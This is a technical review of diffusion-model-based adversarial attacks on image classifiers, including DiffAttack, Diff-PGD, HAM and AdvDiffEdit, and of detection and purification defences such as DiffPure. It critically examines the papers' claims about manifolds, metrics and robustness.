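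The guarantees hold only in the limit. Uncorrected Langevin dynamics converges to the target distribution as the steps shrink and their number grows. The Metropolis correction removes the need for tiny steps, but the chain still has to run long enough. Both methods target the distribution defined by the learned model, which includes malformed mushrooms. The better samplers can take five times as long, and the energy model doubles the memory and computation.

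Du and colleagues also show that their method does not find a sensible product of two distributions when they do not overlap. An attack on an accurate classifier comes close to this situation, because few plausible images receive the wrong label.

### Restricting the guidance to the manifold

The method of He and colleagues, MPGD, does not aim for the exact distribution. It tries to keep each guided step on the manifold. Before each DDIM step adds the predicted noise back, the sampler takes a gradient step on the denoised estimate itself:

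$$\hat x_{0|t}\leftarrow\hat x_{0|t}-c_t\,\nabla_{\hat x_{0|t}}f(\hat x_{0|t}).$$

The gradient no longer has to pass through the diffusion network, which saves time and memory. Two variants add an autoencoder. MPGD-AE passes the estimate through the autoencoder before computing the loss. MPGD-Z encodes the estimate, takes the gradient step on the code and decodes the result.

He et al. prove that the noisy images stay close to where noisy data lie, assuming that the data manifold is a flat subspace, the gradient points along it, and the diffusion network recovers the added noise exactly. The last assumption rules out the difficulty in the two-point example. If the network recovers the noise exactly, each noisy image has only one possible clean image, and the denoised estimate is that image. The first assumption also allows the manifold to include regions without data. In the example, the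 smallest flat subspace that contains $+1$ and $-1$ is the whole line, so the empty midpoint would count as on the manifold.

A second theorem shows that a perfect autoencoder makes the gradient point along the manifold. Perfect means that encoding and then decoding returns every data point unchanged, decoding and then encoding returns every code unchanged, and the decoder reaches the whole manifold and nothing outside it. Under the same assumption, He and colleagues conclude that guidance in a latent diffusion model stays on the manifold automatically. AdvDiff's ImageNet attack and NatADiff both work in the latent space of such a model and still produce artefacts at strong settings, so the assumption fails there.

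"Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion" tests its method, MPGD, by generating faces that should resemble a reference face according to a face-recognition network. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) serves the same purpose as FID, and lower is better. The face loss measures how far the generated face is from the reference.

| Method | KID | Face loss | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.4 |
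| FreeDoM (gradient through the diffusion network) | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.7 |
| LGD-MC | 0.0448 | 0.678 | 14.6 |
| MPGD without autoencoder | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.8 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.8 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.9 |

Adding the autoencoder in MPGD-Z removed most of the rise in KID that guidance had caused, but the faces also matched the reference less well, so some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance. FreeDoM is a fairer comparison for MPGD-Z because the two have almost the same face loss. Their KID differs by only 0.0007 on 1,000 images, so the gain in realism is much less clear than the gain in speed.

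Later methods separate guidance into components more explicitly. *ManifoldGD* (2026) estimates the manifold at each noise level and removes the part of the guidance that points off it. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) requires a sampler to move probability without creating or destroying it, and identifies two components of guidance that violate this requirement. According to *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), what the diffusion network predicts also affects whether guidance stays on the manifold. Even a perfect projection onto the manifold would not make the images follow $p^*$ or prevent their content from changing, for example from a mushroom to a banana.

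### Weighted particles

A third remedy runs many samplers side by side, each called a particle, and corrects their distribution with weights. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive the weights for classifier-free guidance. With guidance weight $w$, the intended distribution at each noise level is proportional to $q_t(x)^{1-w}\,q_t(x\mid y)^{w}$, where $q_t(x)$ and $q_t(x\mid y)$ are the model's distributions without and with the class. Following the mixed score misses this target except in special cases. The correction changes each particle's log weight $\ell_t$ by

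$$d\ell_t=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,w(w-1)\,\big\|\nabla\log q_t(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log q_t(x_t)\big\|^2\,dt.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise scale of the sampler. The correction vanishes at $w=1$, which is ordinary sampling for the class. With stronger guidance, it gives more weight to particles that passed through regions where the two scores disagree. NatADiff uses $w=7.5$, which makes $w(w-1)$ about 49, so a few particles could easily have nearly all the weight.

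The weighted particles follow the target exactly if the learned scores are exact and the number of particles goes to infinity. Skreta and colleagues assume exact scores throughout. Their formula also needs two diffusion models, so it corrects the guidance towards "mushroom" but not the guidance from the victim model towards "banana".

Feynman–Kac steering, which *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced, can handle the victim as well. It targets a diffusion model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of a reward, and minus the victim's loss can serve as the reward. At intermediate steps the sampler scores each particle with a potential $G_t$, then copies high-scoring particles and drops low-scoring ones. *SteerX* (2025), which applies the method to three-dimensional scenes, states the condition on the potentials, which in the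 notation used here is

$$\prod_{t=T}^{0}G_t=e^{-cf(x_0)}.$$

*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow matching, which is related to diffusion. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) continues the work on correctors.

The condition makes errors in the denoised estimate cancel. In the two-point example, let the potential at the noisy step be $e^{-f(0)}=e^{-5}$, and choose the final potential to satisfy the condition. A particle that ends at $+1$ gets a final factor of $e^{5}$ and a total weight of 1. One that ends at $-1$ gets $e^{3}$ and a total weight of $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. After weighting, 88% of the probability lies at $+1$, as under $p^*$, even though the loss at the estimate was badly wrong.

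With few particles, a wrong intermediate value can still worsen the results, because the sampler may drop a particle whose outcome is not yet determined before applying its final factor. The prior also has to produce images that fool the victim often enough. If one unguided image in 1,000 does so, 16 independent images will include none that do about 98% of the time. Copying promising particles improves these odds if the sampler adds fresh noise, but under deterministic DDIM the copies would all become the same image.

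If the particles move without any classifier gradient, the victim influences the final image only through selection. The diffusion model generates the image by itself, so the image should not contain the fine patterns that a gradient can add. An attacker who wants more errors can add the gradient to the particles' steps and correct for it in the weights, but with a finite number of particles the patterns may come back. Both methods still produce malformed mushrooms, because selection by the victim's loss favors them for the same reason that $p^*$ does.

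## DiffAttack and Diff-PGD: altering an existing photograph through a diffusion model

An attacker who starts from a labelled photograph instead of random noise already knows the correct label, as long as the attack leaves the photograph's subject intact. Diff-PGD and DiffAttack, both from 2023, use a diffusion model to take a photograph partway to noise and then denoise it into an image that the classifier gets wrong. The two methods differ in what they limit during this process.

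### Diff-PGD: a gradient through the denoiser

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, start from SDEdit, an editing method that adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then denoises it. Purification does the same thing as a defence. Ordinary PGD shows the classifier the altered image $x^k$, whereas Diff-PGD shows it the denoised version:

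$$x_0^{k}=\mathrm{SDEdit}(x^k,K),\qquad x^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k}L(f(x_0^k),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of denoising steps, and the gradient passes back through all of them. The attack therefore searches for a pixel change that still causes an error after denoising.

After $n$ updates, the attack has produced two images, $x^n$ and its denoised version $x_0^n$. The pixel limit applies only to $x^n$, which looks noisier. Xue and colleagues present $x_0^n$ as the realistic image. Its pixel distance from the photograph is not limited, but it stays close because little noise is added before denoising, usually three steps of a 50-step DDIM sampler.

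A faster version of the attack skips the backward pass through the denoiser and applies the gradient at $x_0^k$ directly to $x^k$, which cuts the time per image from about ten seconds to five. With ten updates and a limit of 16/255, it fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The shortcut treats the denoiser's derivative as a constant. A denoiser that removed every change off the manifold would have a derivative near zero in those directions, so the shortcut discards the part of the gradient that steers changes toward the manifold and leaves only the denoising itself to do so.

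Xue and colleagues also purified the attacked images, using SDEdit with more noise than the attack had used. After purification, PGD succeeded against ResNet-50 35% of the time, $x_0^n$ 72% and $x^n$ 88%. They attribute the advantage over PGD to Diff-PGD's changes lying within the image distribution. But $x^n$, the noisier of the two outputs, survived best, so survival cannot measure how natural an image is. A simpler explanation is that Diff-PGD optimised its images to survive this kind of denoising and PGD did not. On four networks not used in the attack, both outputs succeeded 28% to 38% of the time after purification, compared with 17% to 26% for PGD.

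In a survey for the Diff-PGD paper, 87 participants saw ten photographs, each in a clean, a PGD and a Diff-PGD version, and ticked every version that looked realistic. They ticked the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD ones. PGD noise at 16/255 is often visible, so looking more realistic than the PGD versions is not difficult, and participants were not asked what the pictures showed.

The method can also confine the attack to one region. After each denoising step, the sampler replaces everything outside the region with a noised copy of the original, so that the altered part blends in. For printed patches, Xue and colleagues dropped the limit on pixel changes. They made one patch from a picture of a cat and stuck it on a backpack, which the classifier then labeled "Yorkshire terrier" from several camera angles. "Backpack" would be a better label, although the photographs do contain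 a picture of a furry animal.

### DiffAttack: optimising an inverted latent

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* presents DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AdvDiffuser) released in 2023 and published in a fuller version in 2024. Their goal is transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool a surrogate, a classifier to which the attacker has full access, also fools other classifiers.

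DiffAttack encodes the photograph with Stable Diffusion and runs DDIM inversion for 5 of 20 steps, which gives a slightly noisy latent $z_t$. It then changes this latent to minimise

$$-a\,L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;+\;b\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)\;+\;c\,\|S-S_{\text{fix}}\|_2^2,$$

where $x'$ is the image obtained by denoising and decoding $z_t$. The weights are $a=10$, $b=10{,}000$ and $c=100$, and an optimiser called AdamW makes 30 updates.

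The $a$ term raises the surrogate's loss for the true label. The $b$ term targets the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion denoises with a text prompt, here the class name, and its cross-attention layers record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word. $\bar C$ is the cross-attention map for the class name, averaged over the denoising steps. Minimising its variance spreads attention evenly over the image instead of concentrating it on the object, on the theory that an image that confuses one capable recogniser will confuse others. The $c$ term preserves the layout by keeping the self-attention maps $S$, which record how the parts of the image relate to one another, close to $S_{\text{fix}}$, the maps from the unaltered latent.

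None of these is a hard limit. In one example, the largest pixel change was 0.84 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.063 for the norm-bounded attacks in the same comparison.

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, using six surrogates and eleven classifiers. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. LPIPS measures the distance between the attacked image and its original, using the internal features of a network. S²I-FGSM and PI-FGSM are norm-bounded attacks designed to transfer between models.

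| Surrogate | Attack | Surrogate's accuracy (%) | Average accuracy of the others (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | – | 89.4 | 57.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 0 | 40.9 | 79.8 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | NCF | 11.3 | 57.8 | 70.9 | 0.383 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffAttack | 3.7 | 39.2 | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 0 | 49.0 | 82.9 | 0.155 |
| VGG-19 | DiffAttack | 2.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 0.150 |
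| Inception-v3 | PI-FGSM | 0 | 58.4 | 92.5 | 0.368 |
| Inception-v3 | DiffAttack | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 0.126 |

DiffAttack transferred better than the other attacks when ResNet-50 or VGG-19 was the surrogate model, and it had a much lower FID than the norm-bounded attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM transferred better but greatly reduced image quality.

The attention terms contribute less than the design suggests. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, attacking pixels without the diffusion model left the other networks' average accuracy at 74.5%. Attacking through the diffusion model lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the cross-attention term lowered it only to 65.4%. The shallow inversion does the most to preserve the layout. Without the self-attention term, cutting the inversion from ten steps to five lowered LPIPS from 0.372 to 0.142. Adding the term then lowered it only to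 0.131.

The attack also transfers better when it is allowed to change more of the picture. Without the structure controls, DiffAttack images made on VGG-19 reduced the other networks' average accuracy to 25.5% instead of 38.2%, while FID rose to 96.2 and LPIPS to 0.279. Chen and colleagues warn that uncontrolled edits can destroy most of the original image's content. In that case, some of the extra "errors" would be correct classifications of a changed picture.

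According to the DiffAttack paper, the rival colour attack NCF was unusually successful on a dataset of 200 bird species because species such as the clay-colored sparrow and the black-throated sparrow differ in colour, so recolouring the bird changes its true label. DiffAttack can change plumage too. When the attacks were made using ResNet-50, DiffAttack reduced the other two networks' accuracy on the birds to 18.0% and NCF reduced it to 18.3%, but these figures don't measure how many of the altered images still show the original species.

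### What the latent does to a gradient

The Gaussian example from the product attack shows why an edit to a latent can favour plausible changes. Natural images there have a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 off it, and the classifier's gradient is $w=(1,10)$. For Gaussian data and very small steps, deterministic denoising from noise level $t$ multiplies a change in a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$ by

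$$J=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t\sigma^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Backpropagating to the latent multiplies the gradient by this factor, and mapping the resulting change back to the image multiplies it by the factor again, so a plain gradient step on the latent moves the image by $J^2w$. If the attacker inverts to pure noise, where $\bar\alpha_t=0$, then $J^2=\sigma^2$ and the image moves in the direction $\Sigma w$, exactly as in the product attack with a prior matched to the data.

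An optimiser may rescale the gradient before taking a step. Using only the gradient's sign moves the latent equally far in every coordinate, which leaves only one factor of $J$. The table shows how far each kind of step moves the image off the manifold for each standard deviation it moves along the manifold.

| Where the attack acts | $\bar\alpha_t$ | Plain gradient step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
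| On the pixels | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Slightly noisy latent | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Half-noisy latent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Even a little noise helps a lot in this example because the denoiser is exact. The sign step removes some of the benefit. AdamW also rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its gradient, so DiffAttack may behave more like the last column than the one before it, although the coordinates of a real latent do not align with the manifold as neatly as they do here.

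Deeper inversion can change what a picture contains, because the early, noisy steps of sampling help decide its content. This arithmetic favours the deepest inversion, but it treats images as a single Gaussian, which real images are not. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (ACA, 2023) inverts the photograph all the way to its starting noise and optimises that noise, so the denoiser can redraw large parts of the scene. In a later test on one graphics card, ACA took more than 200 seconds per image and DiffAttack about 30. ScoreAG (Kollovieh and colleagues, 2023) can also transform an existing photograph, but it guides the sampler instead of optimising a latent.

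### Does the edit drift as the image is denoised?

DiffAttack and ACA both perturb a single latent and then let the sampler run. According to *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), the resulting images leave the data manifold because small errors from the initial perturbation accumulate over the denoising steps. A poorly matched text prompt adds to these errors.

As evidence, they take the inner product between the noise that the network predicts while reconstructing the clean photograph and the noise that it predicts on the attacked path. With existing attacks, the two predictions diverge as denoising proceeds, most of all at the last step. The comparison measures departure from the original photograph's path, not distance to the manifold, because a different real photograph or a plausible edit would also lead to different predictions.

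Their method, HAM, acts on each of the last 12 steps of a 30-step path. At every step it simulates the rest of the denoising, computes the classifier's gradient with respect to the current latent and adds momentum from earlier steps, which gives $g_t$. It then removes the part of $g_t$ that points along the predicted noise $n=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ and takes a sign step:

$$\hat z_t=z_t+s_t\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(g_t-\frac{g_t\cdot n}{\|n\|_2^2}\,n\Big).$$

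The step size $s_t$ shrinks with the noise level. Next, HAM resets the mean and spread of each channel to those of the clean latent $z_t^*$ at the same step:

$$\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z_t^*)+\sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}.$$

An ordinary DDIM step follows. Instead of using a text prompt, the network applies its self-attention layers twice so that the picture's structure guides the denoising.

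Wang and colleagues describe the subtraction as a projection onto the manifold's tangent space, the directions that run along the manifold. At low noise, the predicted noise does point off the manifold, but the formula removes only that one direction. For a 10-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, a full projection would remove all 774 such directions.

They also prove, under assumptions about the manifold and the denoiser, that the gradient at the latent already lies almost entirely along the manifold. If so, the subtraction removes little, and the sign step that follows can do more harm than the subtraction does good. In the Gaussian example at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the gradient at the latent is about $(1, 0.14)$, but its sign is $(1,1)$.

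The channel correction is also a weak constraint. It fixes only two numbers per channel, and randomly shuffling a channel's entries would destroy the picture without changing either number.

In the same paper, HAM had higher average transfer from ResNet-50 than DiffAttack (66.6% versus 60.4%) and a lower FID (61.9 versus 62.9). The results for MobileNet-v2 and Swin-B were similar. From Inception-v3, HAM again transferred better than DiffAttack (56.1% versus 34.5%), but its FID was higher (64.7 versus 62.2), and ACA transferred better than either.

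Wang and colleagues' ablation casts doubt on the diagnosis. Perturbing every step while keeping the usual text guidance gave an FID of 69.7, worse than DiffAttack's 62.9. Replacing the text guidance with self-attention lowered it to 62.9, equal to DiffAttack's. Perturbing the intermediate states therefore didn't improve the images by itself, and the prompt may have mattered more than the single initial perturbation. The attacks may also have differed in strength, so this comparison does not settle the cause either.

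### An attack that learns only whether it has succeeded

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang and Cullina assume that the attacker can see only whether the classifier's answer is wrong, so their method, AdvDiffEdit, does not use gradients. It alters a photograph by repeatedly noising and denoising it.

Each round begins with a noise strength between 0 and 1, by default 0.3. The attack draws up to 50 random noise patterns, adds each to the photograph's latent and decodes the one-step denoised estimate, which takes much less compute than full denoising. It keeps the first pattern whose estimate fools the classifier. A short search then makes small random changes to this pattern, keeping a change only if the estimate still fools the classifier and is closer to the original in $\ell_2$ distance. The attack then denoises the latent in full.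 If the resulting image no longer fools the classifier, the next round starts from that image with less noise. If none of the patterns worked, the attack tries again with more noise.

Success depends heavily on how much noise the attack may add:

| Maximum noise strength | Success with refinement (%) | Success without refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 30.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
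| 0.6 | 93.7 | 97.3 |

Most successes therefore needed a strength above 0.4, where the diffusion model redraws much of the photograph. Wang and Cullina stop at 0.6 to avoid changing the content too much. The redrawing alone may cause some of the classifier's errors. If one random redrawing in 20 fooled the classifier, a pool of 50 would contain at least one such image about 92% of the time. The success rate for a single redrawing, with no search, would show how much the search adds. People would also have to judge whether the redrawn images still show the original object.

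AdvDiffEdit is nevertheless a useful comparison for the gradient attacks. It succeeded 96.8% of the time on ResNet-50 and transferred to three other networks 59.5% of the time on average, close to DiffAttack's 61.7%. An attack can evidently transfer well without a classifier gradient, which suggests that much of the transfer comes from changes to the picture's visible content. These results don't show whether those changes are natural variation, flaws in the redrawing or a new object.

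Wang and Cullina say that the method lets them "walk the data manifold". They support the move from strong to weak noise with an informal argument about a margin, which they define as the distance from an image to the nearest one that fools the classifier. They conclude that the attack succeeds when this margin is at least zero. But a distance is never negative, so every image meets this condition, including those the classifier gets right. The intuition behind the schedule may still be sound, since the full denoising can depart less from the estimate when there is less noise. But that intuition is about preserving the classifier's error, not about staying on the data manifold.

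### What the measurements can establish

Both 2026 papers measure image quality mainly by FID and LPIPS, as the DiffAttack paper does. The next table gives results for images made to fool ResNet-50. The success rates count every image a classifier gets wrong, including those it misclassified before the attack. HSJA is a pixel attack that, like AdvDiffEdit, uses only the classifier's decision.

| Attack | Tested by | Fooled ResNet-50 (%) | Average over other networks (%) | FID | LPIPS |
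|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues | 7.3 | 11.9 | 57.8 | 0 |
| ACA | Wang and colleagues | 81.4 | 63.9 | 71.2 | 0.725 |
| ACA | Wang and Cullina | 88.8 | 55.4 | 63.4 | 0.137 |
| DiffAttack | Wang and colleagues | 96.4 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 0.237 |
| DiffAttack | Wang and Cullina | 96.3 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 0.127 |
| HAM | Wang and colleagues | 95.2 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 0.197 |
| AdvDiffEdit | Wang and Cullina | 96.8 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 0.144 |
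| HSJA | Wang and Cullina | 92.0 | 7.1 | 115.0 | 0.043 |

LPIPS and FID can rank attacks in opposite orders. HSJA has by far the lowest LPIPS and the highest FID, because its images stay very close to the originals but carry fine noise that real photographs lack. An attack that changes little gets a low LPIPS, whether or not the change is plausible. A natural edit, such as turning a dog's head, would raise LPIPS without leaving the manifold of natural images. FID comes closer to measuring plausibility, but only for a set of images as a whole.

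The LPIPS for ACA also differs fivefold between the two papers. The attack settings, the LPIPS version or both must have differed, so it's only safe to compare figures within one paper. DiffAttack's success rate when transferred from ResNet-50 was also about 20 points lower in the NatADiff experiments, although two of the networks there were adversarially trained.

Some of these papers also cite resistance to purification as a sign that their changes follow the manifold. In Wang and colleagues' test with DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, HAM succeeded 83.9% of the time and DiffAttack 78.0%. NCF did slightly better than both, at 84.1%, despite its strange colours. Chen and colleagues report that purification restored only 13.9 points of Inception-v3's accuracy on DiffAttack images, fewer than for any other attack. But accuracy after purification was still lower for PI-FGSM, whose noise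 is plainly visible, than for DiffAttack (21.5% against 27.8%).

The manifold of photographs is not known. The closest substitute is a diffusion model that was not used in the attack, and researchers have used such models to detect images made by DiffAttack.

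## Detection and purification: testing attacked images with a diffusion model

In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) tested attacked images with a diffusion model that most of the attacks had not used. They detected nearly all of the attacked images, including those from DiffAttack, and concluded that adversarial examples lie off the manifold that the diffusion model has learned. Purification is based on the theory that a diffusion model moves attacked images back onto the manifold. Both arguments assume that the diffusion model responds to an image's distance from the manifold, and the evidence for that is weaker than it appears from the detection accuracy.

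### Detecting attacks in reconstructed images

The test turns an image $x_0$ into noise by DDIM inversion, $I$, and then runs the deterministic sampler, $R$, to get an image back:

$$x_0' = R(I(x_0)).$$

A ResNet then learns to tell reconstructions of clean images from reconstructions of attacked ones. Lorenz and colleagues collected 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successfully attacked ones, with no overlap between the two sets. They trained the detector on 80% of the images and tested it on 10%, or 1,000 of each kind.

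| Attack on ImageNet | Pixel limit | Detector's accuracy (%) | Attacked images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1/255 | 93.15 | 95.0 | 8.7 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 99.75 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | none | 88.85 | 90.1 | 12.4 |
| DiffAttack | none | 99.9 | 100 | 0.2 |

The detector thus picks up changes of a single brightness level. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, was the hardest to detect.

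Detection accuracy depends heavily on the number of diffusion steps. For PGD at 1/255, it was 96.1% with 2,000 steps, 93.15% with the usual 1,000, 80.3% with 500 and 52.95% with 250. With 250 steps, the detector flagged 98.2% of the attacked images but also 92.3% of the clean ones.

This pattern does not fit the manifold explanation well. With infinitely many steps, DDIM inversion would be exact, and the sampler would return every image unchanged, whether or not it lay on the manifold. More steps therefore bring the reconstruction closer to the input. If attacked images stood out because the diffusion model could not reproduce them, a closer reconstruction should make them harder to detect, yet detection improved. A simpler explanation is that an accurate reconstruction preserves the attack's pixel pattern, which the ResNet then detects, while a coarse one loses it. When Lorenz and colleagues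 repeated the reconstruction several times, the frequency spectra of clean and attacked images came to overlap almost completely, as one would expect if reconstruction errors gradually obscured a faint pattern.

### From "detectable" to "off the manifold"

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the best accuracy that any detector can reach is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{clean}},p_{\text{attacked}})\big),$$

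where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An accuracy of 93.15% therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.86, apart from sampling error. That is good evidence that the distributions differ, but photographs of cats and photographs of dogs also have a total variation distance close to 1, and both kinds lie on the manifold.

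A deterministic transformation cannot make two distributions overlap less, although Lorenz and colleagues illustrate their method with two distributions that do so after the reconstruction. A detector given the original images could compute the reconstructions itself and learn anything that another detector learns from them. The diffusion model can at most make the difference between the distributions easier for a ResNet to learn. Training the same ResNet on the images without reconstructing them would show whether it does, but the paper does not include this comparison. It does list results for SpectralDefense, which uses the frequencies in images and in a network's feature maps and needs no diffusion model. SpectralDefense detected AutoAttack on ImageNet with 97.12% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for the diffusion method.

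The detector also does badly on attacks it has not seen. One version, which Lorenz and colleagues trained on five attacks, handled stronger versions of those five but transferred poorly to others. It seems to have learned the pattern that each attack leaves in an image, because a detector that measured distance from the manifold should have worked on any attack that moves images off the manifold. They call these patterns fingerprints and could often use them to identify which attack had produced an image.

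### What the DiffAttack result may have measured

The 99.9% for DiffAttack is the most relevant figure here, because DiffAttack edits a photograph through a diffusion model and is supposed to keep it plausible. It is also the hardest to interpret, because Lorenz and colleagues do not report whether they processed the clean images in the same way as the attacked ones. They made the attacked images from a separate, compressed version of ImageNet. DiffAttack shrank each image from 256 to 224 pixels a side, and Lorenz and colleagues added black pixels on the left and at the bottom because the diffusion model used for detection needs 256.

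The padding on attacked images is 32 pixels wide. At test time the detector receives only the central 224 pixels. This crop removes 16 pixels from each side and leaves a 16-pixel black band along two edges of every attacked image. If the clean images were not padded in the same way, a ResNet could score close to 100% just by detecting this band.

Even if the images were prepared identically, the result could be due to the generator rather than the attack. DiffAttack passes every photograph through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which may leave traces even without an attack. The detection method adapts DIRE, a 2023 technique for recognising images made by diffusion models. DIRE relies on the observation that a diffusion model reproduces generated images more accurately than real photographs. By that standard, a DiffAttack image could be closer to the model's manifold than a photograph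 is and still be easy to detect.

To separate these explanations, a control experiment could compress, shrink and pad clean photographs as for DiffAttack, then run them through the same encoding, partial inversion, denoising and decoding, but without the classifier's gradient. If the detector flagged these unattacked images as often as the attacked ones, it would have learned to recognize the pipeline. If a new detector could tell the two sets apart, the attack itself would have changed the images in a detectable way.

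PGD needs a different control, namely clean images in which every pixel is randomly raised or lowered by one brightness level. This noise moves an image about as far off the manifold as PGD does, so a detector that responds to distance should flag both. If it flags only PGD, it has learned something specific to the attack. The experiment also kept only attacks that fooled the classifier, so the detector may have learned features that go with misclassification. Testing it on unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong would check for this.

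### Purification as projection

Nie and colleagues introduced the purifier DiffPure in 2022. *Diffusion Models* (2022), a survey, describes an earlier purifier that used an energy-based model instead of a diffusion model. Alotaibi and Ahmed call DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. They also note that an attack named DiffAttack, unrelated to the photo-editing attack of the same name, was designed to defeat DiffPure.

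Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as one adds noise to both. With enough noise, a good diffusion model should therefore turn either a clean or an attacked image into a natural one. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that the natural image has the original class. Suppose the only clean values of a one-pixel image are $+1$ and $-1$, equally likely, and a perfect purifier receives $+1$. Its output is always on the manifold, but it returns $-1$ less than 0.3% of the time with $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ and about 22% of the time with $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$.

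Purifiers therefore use little noise, which by itself does not hide the attack. In experiments by Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, PGD moved CIFAR-10 images an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08, or 2.15 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the noisy versions of the clean and the attacked image are then centred

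$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9}\times 2.15}{\sqrt{0.1}}\approx 6.5$$

standard deviations apart in the direction of the attack. The denoiser has to remove the rest.

The Gaussian example from the product attack, with standard deviations of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 off it, shows what an ideal denoiser would do. On average, purification multiplies a shift in a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$ by

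$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}.$$

At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ this factor is 0.9 along the manifold and 0.0009 off it. Both attacks in that example raised the target logit by 2.02. After purification, the rise is only 0.02 for the attack with the pixel-distance prior and 1.80 for the one with the prior matched to the data. An attack that still works after ideal purification in this setting must have moved the image mostly along the manifold.

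Real purifiers only partly behave like this. Liu and Wei found that the purified images were on average 3.64 from the clean originals, compared with 1.08 for the attacked images. The purified images must therefore be at least $3.64-1.08=2.56$ from the attacked ones on average. A strict projection would return the nearest point on the manifold, so it would not move the images that far when the clean originals, which are on the manifold, are closer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers seldom undo a perturbation and more often weaken it or change its direction.

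Most of the extra distance comes from the purifier's own random noise. When Liu and Wei held that noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of images around a clean one from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. They attribute the shrinkage to directions off the manifold and find that changes along it largely remain, as in the Gaussian example. Purification also lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, but purifiers with a lower FID were not consistently more robust. How closely the purified images resemble natural ones as a set therefore does not explain how well a purifier defends a classifier.

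### DiffBreak's objection

The case for DiffPure as a defence rested on its high accuracy under attack, but later tests have repeatedly found lower figures. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in how earlier evaluations computed gradients through the purifier. They also objected to judging a randomised defence by a single run. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In all rows but the last, the attack can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The classifier is not the same in every row.

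| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten purifications | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications must succeed | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes with a limit on LPIPS, majority vote | 3.13 |

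Requiring all ten runs to succeed is strict, because an image that the defence classifies correctly 90% of the time passes ten independent runs only 35% of the time. This requirement suits a setting where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The majority vote better reflects the typical outcome for an image, but even with the vote, DiffPure's accuracy is far below its original figure. The result in the last row is the most damaging to DiffPure, because the vote gives almost no protection against smooth changes spread over many pixels. On ImageNet, the same kind of attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero for all three classifiers.

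Kassis and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to the usual argument for purification, which treats the diffusion model as a fixed filter that returns natural images whatever it receives. The model's score network is itself a neural network with errors, and an attacker who computes the gradient through the purifier can exploit them. According to their theorem, such an attack optimises the whole denoising path so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong.

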